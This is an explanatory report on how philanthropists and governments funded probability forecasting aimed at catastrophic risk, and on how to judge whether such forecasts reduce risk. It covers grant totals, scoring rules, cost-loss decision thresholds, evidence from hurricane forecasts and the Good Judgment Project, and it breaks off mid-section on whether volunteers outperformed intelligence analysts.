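# The Track Record of Forecasting and Epistemic Infrastructure in Reducing Catastrophic Risk

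## What was paid for

Since about 2015, a small number of philanthropists have paid for probability forecasts about wars, epidemics and advances in artificial intelligence, and for the websites, panels and software that produce them. Some governments have run their own programmes. A probability forecast gives the percentage chance that a defined event will happen by a defined date, as weather services have done for decades. This work falls under epistemic infrastructure, meaning institutions and tools that help many people form accurate shared beliefs. Its backers hoped it would improve decisions about catastrophic risk, the chance of an event that kills or harms people on a very large scale, such as a severe pandemic, a nuclear war or an AI disaster.

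The case for forecasting in numbers is that words like "probably", which may mean 60% or 90%, leave no way to check later whether the speaker's judgement deserved trust. Coefficient Giving, the American philanthropic funder behind much of this work (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), points out this ambiguity. The evidence that made forecasting seem worth funding came largely from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. *Forecasting*, Open Philanthropy's web page about its programme, credits him with showing that selecting excellent forecasters, training them and combining their answers can make forecasts more accurate, even on elections and geopolitical crises. The most accurate forecasters in his and later tournaments became known as superforecasters.

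### How forecasters keep score

Scoring a forecast requires a precisely worded question. For example, whoever writes "Will the World Health Organization declare an international emergency over H5N1 bird flu before 1 January 2028?" has to specify in advance which announcement counts and which source settles a dispute. Resolution is when someone settles the question by those criteria.

Once a question resolves, the usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

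Squaring the error rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *p* but reports *q*, their expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Only the second term depends on the report, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*, so an honest report gives the best expected score. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report certainty. Statisticians call a rule that rewards honest reports a proper scoring rule. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call for AI forecasting and reasoning projects that closed in February 2026, defined accuracy by rules of this type.

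A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is only one part of accuracy, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. Suppose fifty of a hundred questions turn out "yes". One forecaster says 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Another says 90% on fifty questions, of which forty-five turn out "yes", and 10% on the other fifty, of which five do. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores 0.09 because those forecasts separate the likely events from the unlikely ones. Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions were, so comparing two forecasters' scores means little unless they answered the same questions.

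An aggregate forecast combines many people's forecasts into one, for instance by taking the median or the mean. If three people give 60%, 70% and 95% to an event that happens, their scores average about 0.084, while the mean of their forecasts, 75%, gets a better score of 0.0625. The mean forecast always scores at least as well as its contributors do on average, and the gain equals the variance among their forecasts. The median doesn't guarantee this, but a single extreme forecast affects it less. Averaging gains nothing when everyone makes the same mistake.

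Combining forecasts from a small group seems to provide most of the benefit of combining forecasts at all. A researcher involved with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, reported that five forecasts already provide much of the benefit and that combining forecasts cut mean squared error by about 60% in the platform's data. The researcher was commenting on a 2026 essay, *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*.

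### What the money bought

**Platforms and tournaments.** A forecasting platform is a website that collects, combines and scores probability forecasts without trading. Most of the philanthropic money for platforms went to Metaculus, where members of the public answer questions about world events. Open Philanthropy lists three grants for developing the site, worth $5.5 million, $3 million and $2.75 million. It also lists $100,000 for an AI forecasting tournament, which is a contest on a set list of questions. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Forecasting Tournaments* describes a further grant of $532,400 for contests between large language models and people. Open Philanthropy lists that grant under AI risk, so a total for "forecasting" leaves it out.

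Other funding went to tools for a narrower set of users. The RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, received a two-year gift of $3.4 million in August 2024, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform*. (Good Ventures is the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money.) The gift was formally for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion, and he used it for a platform for professional forecasters and RAND staff. Open Philanthropy also gave $550,000 to Sage, which makes the prediction-recording tool Fatebook and the training site Quantified Intuitions, and $610,000 to Mantic, a company working to make language models better forecasters and apply them to AI governance.

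**Expert panels and research.** The largest single recipient was the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded. Metaculus takes forecasts from anyone who signs up, whereas the institute recruits domain experts and often puts the same questions to superforecasters. It also studies forecasting methods. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* reproduces the text of a December 2022 award of $6,305,675 over three years to develop forecasting as a way to improve public policy and reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* records a February 2025 award of $10,080,000 over three years for work that included estimating such risks and looking for early warning signals. Smaller grants supported an analysis of past forecasting competitions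 ($60,000) and a project with forecasters who disagree about AI ($150,000). The institute also received a $75,000 prize for its write-up of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

The institute's chief executive, replying to the critical essay, said that most of its funding had gone to AI. Its AI projects include the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly asks experts for forecasts, and ForecastBench, which tests how well AI systems forecast. He also argued that panels are better than markets for some questions, because policymakers want to cite the sort of expert who rarely joins a public platform. Policymakers also often need conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens or a policy is adopted, and he argued that markets are poorly suited to eliciting these.

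Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment Inc., a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, $150,000 for forecasts on H5N1, $231,000 for a review of the risk from power-seeking AI and $75,500 for forecasts on COVID-19.

**Prediction markets.** In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 sells for 63 cents, the price implies a probability of roughly 63%. Philanthropists provided much less money than commercial investors. *Forecasting is Way Overrated* counts millions of dollars in grants to and investments in Manifold, where trading does not normally involve real money, while the commercial exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket have each raised billions. It estimates total trading at about $500 billion a year. That figure measures turnover, much of it on sport and cryptocurrency prices, not how much anyone spent to learn about a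 pandemic or a war.

**Sensemaking tools** are software that helps people reason, check claims or build estimates, and they need not produce a scored forecast. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit, maintained Guesstimate, a spreadsheet that calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, and developed Squiggle, a programming language for estimates under uncertainty. Its founder announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that, after about seven years of operation, it would keep the main tools running but build nothing new. The Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving and the Foresight Institute had all funded it. In its call for proposals, Coefficient Giving sought AI tools of the same broad kind, such as fact-checkers, programs that trace a claim to its origin, and argument analysers.

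Projects can fit more than one of these categories. A tournament for language models, for example, is a contest, a piece of research and a test of an AI product. A superforecaster at Founders Pledge, another funder, has proposed sorting the grants by aim instead: better calibration, wider use of forecasting, forecasting capacity inside influential institutions, and forecasts as a public good. Knowing a grant's aim helps in reading a budget. Founders Pledge's latest large grant in the area started a forecasting practice at a think tank on international security to change how an institution reasons. Several of the people the superforecaster interviewed before the grant regarded good forecasts as almost a by-product.

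### How much, and when

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began making forecasting grants in 2015. Its AI governance team handled them until August 2023, when the funder hired Tereick to lead its forecasting work. *New Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024) announced forecasting as an official focus area, with two full-time staff, on 19 February 2024. On 25 February 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, which closed on 30 March. Key forecasting grants continue through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI. Coefficient Giving gave no reason for the closure in either notice.

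The wind-down came midway through a funding round for AI forecasting and reasoning tools. Coefficient Giving had promised $8–10 million for the round, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million. It committed to continue evaluating the proposals but told applicants to expect fewer awards than it had planned.

The funder's individual grant records make a partial check on the totals possible. Adding up the awards described above that fall under its forecasting heading gives this:

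| Recipient | What the money was for | Sum of listed grants |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panels, tournaments, research on methods | $16.67 million |
| Metaculus | Public platform, AI tournament | $11.35 million |
| RAND Corporation | Platform for forecasters and RAND staff | $3.40 million |
| Mantic | AI forecasting | $0.61 million |
| Sage | Forecasting software | $0.55 million |
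| Good Judgment Inc. | Forecasts on H5N1, COVID-19 and AI | $0.46 million |
| **Total** | | **$33.04 million** |

Before it changed its name, Open Philanthropy reported 31 grants totalling more than $44 million. The six recipients in the table received about three quarters of that, and the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus together received well over half. Later grants would have raised the total, so about $50 million is a reasonable estimate for the whole programme, including the years before it had its own staff. The final sum depends on the size of the last round.

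A commenter on the critical essay puts forecasting grants for 2025 at $15.9 million. This is consistent with the grant records, which include a $10.08 million award to the Forecasting Research Institute in February. Because that award covers three years of work, the 2025 total makes the institute's yearly spending look higher than it was. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion that year, so forecasting received less than 1.6% of the funder's total.

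The critic's figure is about twice as large. *Forecasting is Way Overrated* puts spending on "the EA side" near $100 million. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good. Its donors overlap heavily with Coefficient Giving's circle. The estimate includes the Forecasting Research Institute, Metaculus, the Good Judgment Project, the Swift Centre (a British forecasting consultancy), Sage, Manifold and Squiggle. It covers donors besides Coefficient Giving, and it combines donations with investments, which can in principle be recovered. It excludes the billions that commercial exchanges raised.

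Some parts of the post's $100 million total are doubtful. A representative of the Swift Centre replied that the centre had never received millions in funding and earned most of its income from clients. The author accepted the correction and explained that the totals came from Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving spreadsheets. The post also credits Sage with millions, but the table shows a single grant of $550,000. The $100 million total may still be roughly right, since money from other donors and early investments could fill much of the gap, but the post has no itemised list to check it against.

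The definition of forecasting affects the total as much as any arithmetic error does. Another commenter guessed that perhaps $10 million a year of the money devoted to AI and the long-term future goes to forecasting. He or she thought that even this figure required counting *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development, and METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, both of which many people would class as AI research. The critic welcomed the fund's closure but still expected Coefficient Giving to make at least $5 million of forecasting grants in each of 2026 and 2027.

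### The intended route to lower risk

Open Philanthropy's stated ultimate goal was to "enable more high-quality forecasts on questions relevant to high-stakes decisions", especially decisions about existential and global catastrophic risks, and to "ensure that these forecasts are taken into account by the relevant decision-makers". Grants would fund forecasts, the forecasts would reach decision-makers, and the decision-makers would choose differently because of them. The focus on catastrophic risks implies a further step, in which those different decisions make disaster less likely.

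Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* says the $5.5 million award of May 2022 was expected to give Open Philanthropy, its grantees and many others better tools for planning against extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* gives a similar rationale for the April 2024 grant, saying that more accurate and better calibrated forecasts would help people who work on AI and pandemics. Open Philanthropy was therefore paying partly for tools it would use itself. Its grantmakers had long attached probabilities to the outcomes of grants they approved, and its forecasting team managed that practice as well as making grants.

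In its 2026 call for proposals, Coefficient Giving was more specific than before about which forecasts could change a decision. A rise in a candidate's chance of winning from 45% to 60% would give most people no reason to act differently, even if the election mattered a great deal. The funder preferred conditional forecasts, such as the emissions to expect under a given carbon tax, and sets of forecasts detailed enough to act on, such as hurricane rates by region. It also wanted AI tools that would break a vague question into measurable parts or explain the reasoning behind a forecast, because it believed that an accuracy record alone often fails to persuade officials. Catastrophic risk remained its main interest, but it expected only a minority of the projects to address that risk directly.

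Tereick wrote in the announcement that the team was "as of yet uncertain about the most promising type of project" and would try several, while continuing to support research and the forecasting community as prerequisites for anything more useful. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive gives a history consistent with this, in which academic work established that forecasting could be improved, platforms then spread it, and deliberate efforts to put forecasts in front of decision-makers mostly began only in the last few years.

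## How to tell whether a forecast reduced a risk

Open Philanthropy intended the forecasts it funded to make officials better informed, which would lead them to make different decisions. This can fail at any stage, so an evaluator needs separate evidence for each one. Evidence about accuracy is the easiest to collect, but it shows very little about whether officials learned from a forecast or decided differently because of it.

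Doctors ran into the same problem with medical scanners, which can produce sharp images that radiologists read correctly without changing the patient's treatment. *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (1991) arranges the evidence about scans in a hierarchy. From lowest to highest, the levels are the technical quality of the image, diagnostic accuracy, the effect on the doctor's thinking, the effect on the treatment plan, the effect on the patient's health, and the costs and benefits for society. Success at a lower level is necessary for success at a higher one but does not guarantee it.

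### Five levels of evidence

A similar hierarchy works for forecasts.

| Level | What would show it | Why the next level may still fail |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast was accurate | On resolved questions, the forecasts score better than a simple alternative, such as how often similar events happened in the past | Nobody with authority may see it |
| It reached a decision-maker | A briefing note, email or meeting record puts it in front of someone with authority before they decided | The reader may ignore, distrust or misread it |
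| The decision-maker used it | Drafts, minutes or interviews show people weighing it | People may quote it to support a choice they had already made |
| It changed the decision | A plan written before the forecast arrived, or the conduct of a similar body that never received it, shows that they would otherwise have chosen differently | The new choice may be no better than the old one |
| The changed decision lowered the risk | Deaths, damage or the chance of disaster fell compared with what would have happened without the forecast | – |

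Evaluators can easily mistake the use of a forecast for a change in a decision. Suppose a health ministry has already budgeted for a vaccine stockpile, and the minister announces the stockpile in a speech that cites a forecast of a 30% chance of a severe outbreak. The speech shows that the minister found the forecast useful, but the ministry would have bought the vaccine anyway. To show that the forecast changed the decision, an evaluator needs to know what officials intended before they saw it. An earlier draft of the budget is better evidence of this than an interview, since an official asked a year later may not remember, or may want to please whoever paid for the forecast.

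A forecast reduced a risk if the risk is lower than it would have been without the forecast. Accuracy doesn't guarantee this, because an accurate forecast can lead officials to buy a safeguard that doesn't work or to move staff away from a larger danger. A badly mistaken warning can also prompt a precaution that turns out to be useful. One good outcome is therefore weak evidence that the forecast caused it.

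### When a forecast should change a decision

Whether an official ought to act on a forecast depends on the cost of acting as well as on the probability. Meteorologists have a simple model of this choice, which goes back to the 1920s. Suppose a bad event would cost someone *L*, and by paying *C* beforehand they can avoid the whole loss. If they pay, their cost is *C* whether or not the event comes. If they don't pay, they lose *L* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so their expected cost is *pL*. Paying is cheaper on average when *pL* is greater than *C*, which gives the cost-loss rule:

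act if *p* > *C*/*L*.

A decision-maker should act only when the probability of the event exceeds the ratio *C*/*L*, the decision threshold. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) applies this rule to a regional governor deciding whether to evacuate a coastal city ahead of a possible hurricane. *C* is the cost of the evacuation, and *L* is the loss it would prevent, including human suffering as well as money. If *C* is a tenth of *L*, the governor should evacuate once the chance of the hurricane exceeds 10%, even though most such evacuations will turn out to have been unnecessary.

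In practice, the probability at which a precaution becomes worthwhile is often low. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* collects estimates of about 3% for protecting drying raisins from rain, 2–5% for orchard owners, 1–12% for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 12.5% for gritting winter roads. A pandemic or a nuclear war would do so much damage, relative to the cost of most precautions, that the threshold may be well below 1%.

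If the precaution removes only a share *e* of the loss, paying *C* saves *epL* on average, and the threshold rises to *C*/(*eL*). A safeguard that prevents half the damage therefore needs twice the probability to justify it. A probability forecast alone gives no information about *e*. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason why decision-makers have underused forecasts, since an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether any particular action would change it. Conditional forecasts, which Coefficient Giving came to prefer, are an attempt to estimate *e*.

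*L* is harder to estimate for a global catastrophe than for a field of raisins. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, reports published estimates of the value of preventing one that range from $10 billion to infinity. For a $20 million precaution that fully works, the threshold would be 0.2% at the bottom of that range and zero at the top. If the threshold is zero, any chance of catastrophe justifies acting, so a better estimate of that chance can't change the decision. Barrett avoids having to price the catastrophe by ranking precautions by how much they cut its annual probability per dollar. Research is then valuable when it could change the ranking. One of his examples compares deflecting asteroids with stockpiling food. Food would also help after a nuclear war, so a higher estimate of the chance of nuclear war would favour the stockpile.

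### What a forecast is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect a decision to be because a piece of information arrives before it. This value depends on the threshold and on officials' behaviour, as a worked example shows.

Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and would prevent a $2 billion loss, so it is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 1%. Officials think the chance is 0.6% and don't buy it. Their expected loss is 0.6% of $2 billion, or $12 million, which is less than the $20 million the safeguard costs.

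Now suppose a forecasting team can study the question first. Its well-calibrated forecast will be either 2% (with probability 0.2) or 0.25% (with probability 0.8). The average forecast is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.25% = 0.6%, the same as the officials' starting estimate. The two must match because officials who expected the study to raise their estimate should have raised it already.

If the forecast is 2%, officials buy the safeguard and pay $20 million. If it is 0.25%, they do without and face an expected loss of $5 million. Their expected cost before they see the forecast is

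0.2 × $20 million + 0.8 × $5 million = $8 million.

That is $4 million less than before, so officials should pay up to $4 million for the forecast. The chance of the disaster also falls from 0.6% to 0.2%.

Now suppose the officials are slow or sceptical and act on the high forecast only one time in ten. Buying the safeguard when the risk is 2% saves $20 million on average, because it costs $20 million and avoids an expected loss of $40 million. The probability that the forecast is high and officials act on it is 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02, so the forecast is now worth only $0.4 million. The forecast is just as accurate, but low uptake, meaning that decision-makers seldom act on the forecasts they receive, has removed nine tenths of its value.

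A different team's method might only be able to produce forecasts of 0.3% or 0.8%. Officials would not buy the safeguard in either case, so the forecast would be worth nothing for this decision, however accurate it was. If forecasters instead knew for certain whether the disaster was coming, officials could buy the safeguard only when they needed it. The expected cost would fall to 0.6% of $20 million, or $120,000, which makes perfect information worth $11.88 million. Barrett treats a figure like this as an upper limit on what anyone should spend on reducing uncertainty, since real research never removes all of it.

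The Brier score barely penalizes the errors that matter here. If the true chance is 2% and a forecaster reports 0.25%, the expected penalty is the square of 0.0175, or about 0.0003. Reporting 60% when the true chance is 50% carries a penalty of 0.01, about thirty times as large. Yet the first error would lead officials to forgo a saving worth $20 million on average, while the second might not change anyone's mind.

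Richardson shows that the Brier skill score, which measures improvement over always forecasting an event's long-run frequency, equals the average value of the forecasts to users whose thresholds for acting are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Few of those users have a threshold near 1%, so the score can be low even when the forecasts are useful to people who do. His example is five-day forecasts of heavy rain from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an event that occurred about 2% of the time. The forecasts had a Brier skill score of only 0.06, but users with suitably low thresholds got roughly 60% of the benefit that perfect forecasts would have given them.

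The American meteorologist Allan Murphy wrote in 1993 that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and gain it only by influencing decisions. He also reported that a forecast can score better on one measure of quality without becoming more valuable. For example, a forecaster who improves on ninety election questions but lowers their estimate for an engineered pandemic from 2% to 0.25% may earn a better average score while giving worse advice. A guide to checking forecasts from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives clear skies over the Sahara as an example of an accurate forecast that helps hardly anyone. In a 2025 article for business forecasters in Foresight, the consultant James Taylor recommends mapping the decision before building the forecast, so that forecasters know what accuracy and lead time the decision requires.

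### Where the whole chain is visible

Weather forecasting has the best evidence that forecasts reduce harm. Palmer and Richardson rate the value of weather forecasts on a scale from 0, the benefit of knowing only how often an event usually happens, to 1, the benefit of a perfect forecast. On that scale, the value of ECMWF's probability forecasts of rainfall in Europe doubled over about fifteen years. This is *potential* value, which users would gain if each of them knew their threshold and followed the cost-loss rule. It expresses accuracy in economic terms and is not evidence that anyone behaved that way.

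Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, a working paper that they revised in February 2026, studied what people did. They reconstructed the official forecasts for all 31 hurricanes that struck the continental United States between 2005 and 2022, county by county, and matched them with federal spending and damage. Their results cover most of the five levels:

- Forecasts became more accurate. After the destructive seasons of 2004 and 2005, the federal weather agency began a programme to improve hurricane forecasts. Errors in forecast wind speed had been shrinking by about 0.4% a year before 2007 and shrank by about 3% a year afterwards.
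- Officials acted on them. Counties with forecasts of hurricane-force winds received $36 million more in federal money for protective work, such as evacuations and temporary levees, than counties with forecasts of weaker winds.
- Errors caused harm. When forecasters underestimated the wind in a county by 10 metres per second, damage there was about $220 million higher than after a perfect forecast, and federal spending on recovery was $20 million higher.

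Molina and Rudik compared counties that had similar wind and rain but different forecasts, so they could attribute the extra damage to the forecast error and to the preparations that people failed to make because of it. They then estimated what the hurricanes since 2007 would have cost if forecasts had kept improving at the earlier, slower pace. The faster improvement cut total costs, including the cost of protection, by 19%, or about $2 billion per hurricane. The programme's budget from 2009 to 2019 totalled about $250 million.

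The federal records used in the study don't date the protective spending, so some of it may have happened after landfall, although the economists' checks suggest that this doesn't explain the result. They also inferred the value of private precautions from damage instead of observing the precautions directly. But the forecasts would still have paid for themselves even if the $2 billion figure were wrong by a wide margin.

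This was possible because hurricanes strike many counties year after year, which gives economists thousands of comparisons, and because preparation doesn't change a storm's wind speed. Forecasters can therefore check their predictions against the storm even when people heed every warning.

### Why rare catastrophes hide the evidence

In the worked example, a forecast that officials always followed cut the chance of disaster from 0.6% to 0.2%. That is a large reduction, but it prevents an average of one disaster in every 250 such decisions, and no government makes that many decisions about engineered pandemics.

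A single case is even less informative. Suppose the forecast is 2% and officials buy the safeguard. In 49 cases out of 50, the disaster would not have happened anyway. In the other, the safeguard prevents a $2 billion loss. Either way, the public sees a $20 million bill and no disaster, so nobody can tell whether the safeguard was needed.

A forecast is self-defeating if it prompts action that prevents the predicted event, and the usual scoring methods penalise it. If forecasters give a 60% chance of a serious outbreak, the government closes the affected markets, and the outbreak never comes, the forecasters get a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 they would have got for saying 50%. They could instead publish two conditional forecasts, one for a government that closes the markets and one for a government that doesn't. Once the government has closed the markets, though, only the first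 can be scored, and the one that justified the closure never will be. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by predicting something that the response won't change, like a hurricane's wind speed.

A forecast can also make the event it predicts more likely. For example, a published forecast of a shortage can start people hoarding, and forecasters would then get credit for foreseeing an event they helped to cause. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) notes that marketing researchers had already studied business forecasts that alter the outcome by influencing which products companies develop.

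After a catastrophe, public attention turns to whoever predicted it, but this is a poor test of skill. Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the problem by simulating 10,000 cases with two forecasters. One made the best possible use of the available information, and the other, the "extremist", always added a large constant to that forecast. The extremist did far worse over all the cases, with a mean squared error of 6.96 against 0.67, but looked better on the most extreme 5% of outcomes, with 1.61 against 2.12. An evaluator who examines only disasters will therefore reward people who always predict disaster. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who expect to be judged this way have a reason to exaggerate, because nobody will check their false alarms.

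The penalty for missing a disaster can be severe. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter for not warning the public and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld the official's sentence, which had by then been reduced to two years.

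The sounder method is to check calibration, which means grouping cases by forecast rather than by outcome. This works well for rainfall, but for catastrophes an evaluator would need hundreds of resolved forecasts to distinguish a true rate of 2% from one of 0.25%.

The number of false alarms alone doesn't show whether a warning system is well run. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, modelled a hazard that strikes one day in thirty and costs ten times as much as protecting against it. With a warning system of a given skill, users who wanted the lowest average cost should have accepted false alarms on about 8% of the days when the hazard doesn't strike, while users who wanted to limit losses in their worst months should have accepted them on about 23%. Governments that care more about avoiding ruin than about average cost are like the second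 group, so a well-run early warning system for catastrophes will often look overcautious.

Frequent false alarms are still harmful, since people may stop listening. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* proposes a way of valuing forecasts that includes a penalty for this loss of trust. Overestimates of wind speed slightly reduced damage in Molina and Rudik's data, but they caution against deliberately inflating forecasts, partly because people may comply less with later warnings. In the worked example, such a loss of trust would explain why officials act one time in ten.

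An evaluator has to piece together evidence that a forecast lowered the risk of a rare catastrophe. The evaluator can look for a documented change of decision and for separate evidence that the precaution works, such as a vaccine trial or an engineering test. Combining these with the probability of the disaster gives an estimate of the reduction in risk. But that probability usually comes from forecasters too, so the estimate is no more reliable than their forecasts.

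### Benefits that do not depend on a threshold

People who commission forecasts often say that the number mattered less than the work of producing it. Sarma and colleagues make this case for forecasts of artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They compare such forecasts to the scenarios that defence planners use. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They look for situations that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for, and develop responses. On this view, a forecast can be useful before anyone trusts its exact value.

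One benefit of forecasting is clearer reasoning. To write a question that can be resolved, people have to define what they are worried about. The cost-loss rule can also show what probability a decision implies. An official who turns down a $20 million safeguard against a $2 billion loss is acting as if the chance of that loss is below 1%, and may not realise it.

Using numbers also exposes disagreement. In the worked example, two advisers who both call the risk "serious" would disagree about buying the safeguard if one meant 0.3% and the other 3%. Others may agree on the size of the risk but differ over what they would sacrifice to avoid it, and more forecasting won't settle that argument. Sarma and colleagues want experts to establish whether they disagree about facts, theories or values, which they consider more useful to decision-makers than a consensus.

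Forecasts may also prompt earlier preparation, and the cost-loss rule can capture part of this benefit when applied to a cheaper action. The forecast that could only be 0.3% or 0.8% was worth nothing to officials considering the $20 million safeguard. But if they could pay $1.4 million for advance supply contracts that would avert a tenth of the $2 billion loss, the threshold for signing would be $1.4 million divided by $200 million, or 0.7%. Officials who initially put the risk at 0.6% would not sign without the forecast, and would sign if it came in at 0.8%, which makes the forecast worth about $120,000. An evaluator who considers only the largest decision will miss these gains.

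Some preparation doesn't depend on a single threshold. Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on events that would make a government reconsider its plans, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Having this list can save time later even if nobody assigns probabilities to the events on it.

These benefits are plausible, but Sarma and colleagues support them mainly by analogy with defence planning rather than with measured results. An evaluator can still look for evidence of them, such as a contingency plan officials wrote earlier than they otherwise would have, a list of triggers they consulted, or a dispute they narrowed to one factual question. A good scenario exercise without probabilities might produce the same evidence, so anyone crediting the forecast has to show what the probabilities added.

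## Checking accuracy on short-range world events

Forecasters' record is best documented on political and economic questions that resolve within about a year. The founding result comes from Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a programme run from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on questions like those intelligence analysts face, such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. Each team recruited its own forecasters and combined their answers in its own way, and IARPA scored every team by the same rule. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest as a test of clashing views on whether anyone could improve such judgements.

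Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which won by a wide margin every year. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, IARPA stopped funding the other four teams after the second year, and the project went on to compete against control groups and intelligence analysts. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) report in *Superforecasting* that the programme involved more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions.

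### How the winning team improved its forecasts

The project ran randomised experiments inside the tournament, so its results show fairly precisely which of its methods helped. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years. The volunteers all had at least a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of tests before they could enter. They received a flat payment, $150 in the first year, regardless of how well they forecast.

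Some volunteers took a training module of about 45 minutes. The more effective of two versions taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before, average the available polls, models and expert opinions, and watch for overconfidence. The project also had some people forecast alone, some forecast alone while seeing the spread of other people's answers, and some debate the questions on a website in teams of up to 25. At the end of the first year, the project put the most accurate 2%, the first superforecasters, into five teams of twelve.

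The table gives average Brier scores in the second year for questions that stayed open at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used a 0-to-2 version of the score, so the figures here are half of theirs, to match the 0-to-1 scale used so far.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
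| In a team, no training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| In a team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle two weeks, training alone cut the error by about 8%, teamwork alone by 18%, and the two together by 28%. Superforecasters had about half the error of untrained people working alone. Forecasters could choose which questions to answer, which makes these raw averages harder to interpret. But training and teamwork also both helped in the main analysis, which compared people within each question. They still helped after the researchers adjusted for some people having more news to go on because they forecast later or updated more often.

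The superforecasters' lead is harder to interpret, because the project chose them for their record instead of assigning them at random. Their scores reflect their skill, the benefit of working with other skilled people, and possibly some luck in the first year. Luck can't have been the main factor, because lucky people should have drifted back towards the average, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the superforecasters stayed accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions.

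Good forecasters also differed from poor ones in ways that a recruiter could look for. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) examined 743 participants and found that the accurate ones tended to have higher cognitive ability, more political knowledge and more open-minded thinking. How often people revised their forecasts was the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that a statistical model built on such factors had a multiple correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, which means that the model accounted for about 41% of the variation in accuracy between people.

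The last step was to combine the forecasts. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes a rule that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. Without the weights, the rule converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), takes the geometric mean of the odds, raises it to a power *a*, and converts the result back into a probability. For example, forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80% have odds of 1.5, 2.33 and 4, with a geometric mean of 2.41. The combined forecast is 71% with *a* = 1 and 85% with *a* = 2.

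Pushing the average toward 0 or 1 makes sense when people hold different pieces of evidence. If three people each have a separate reason to think an event likely, the group has more reason to be confident than any one of them, and a plain average doesn't reflect that. If all three read the same newspaper article, they have no extra evidence to combine, and *a* should be close to 1. The project estimated *a* from its data. The rule beat the simple average of a control group by as much as 60%, though that gain probably came from better forecasters as well as the better formula.

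The project also found that rounding the superforecasters' answers to the nearest 10% made them significantly less accurate. US intelligence analysts use an even coarser scale of seven phrases, from "remote" to "almost certainly", which may discard information that a good forecaster has.

### Whether the volunteers beat the analysts

The project became famous for a stronger claim, reported in a November 2013 *Washington Post* column, that its top forecasters did about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secret data. Retellings often shorten this to the claim that amateurs beat the CIA.

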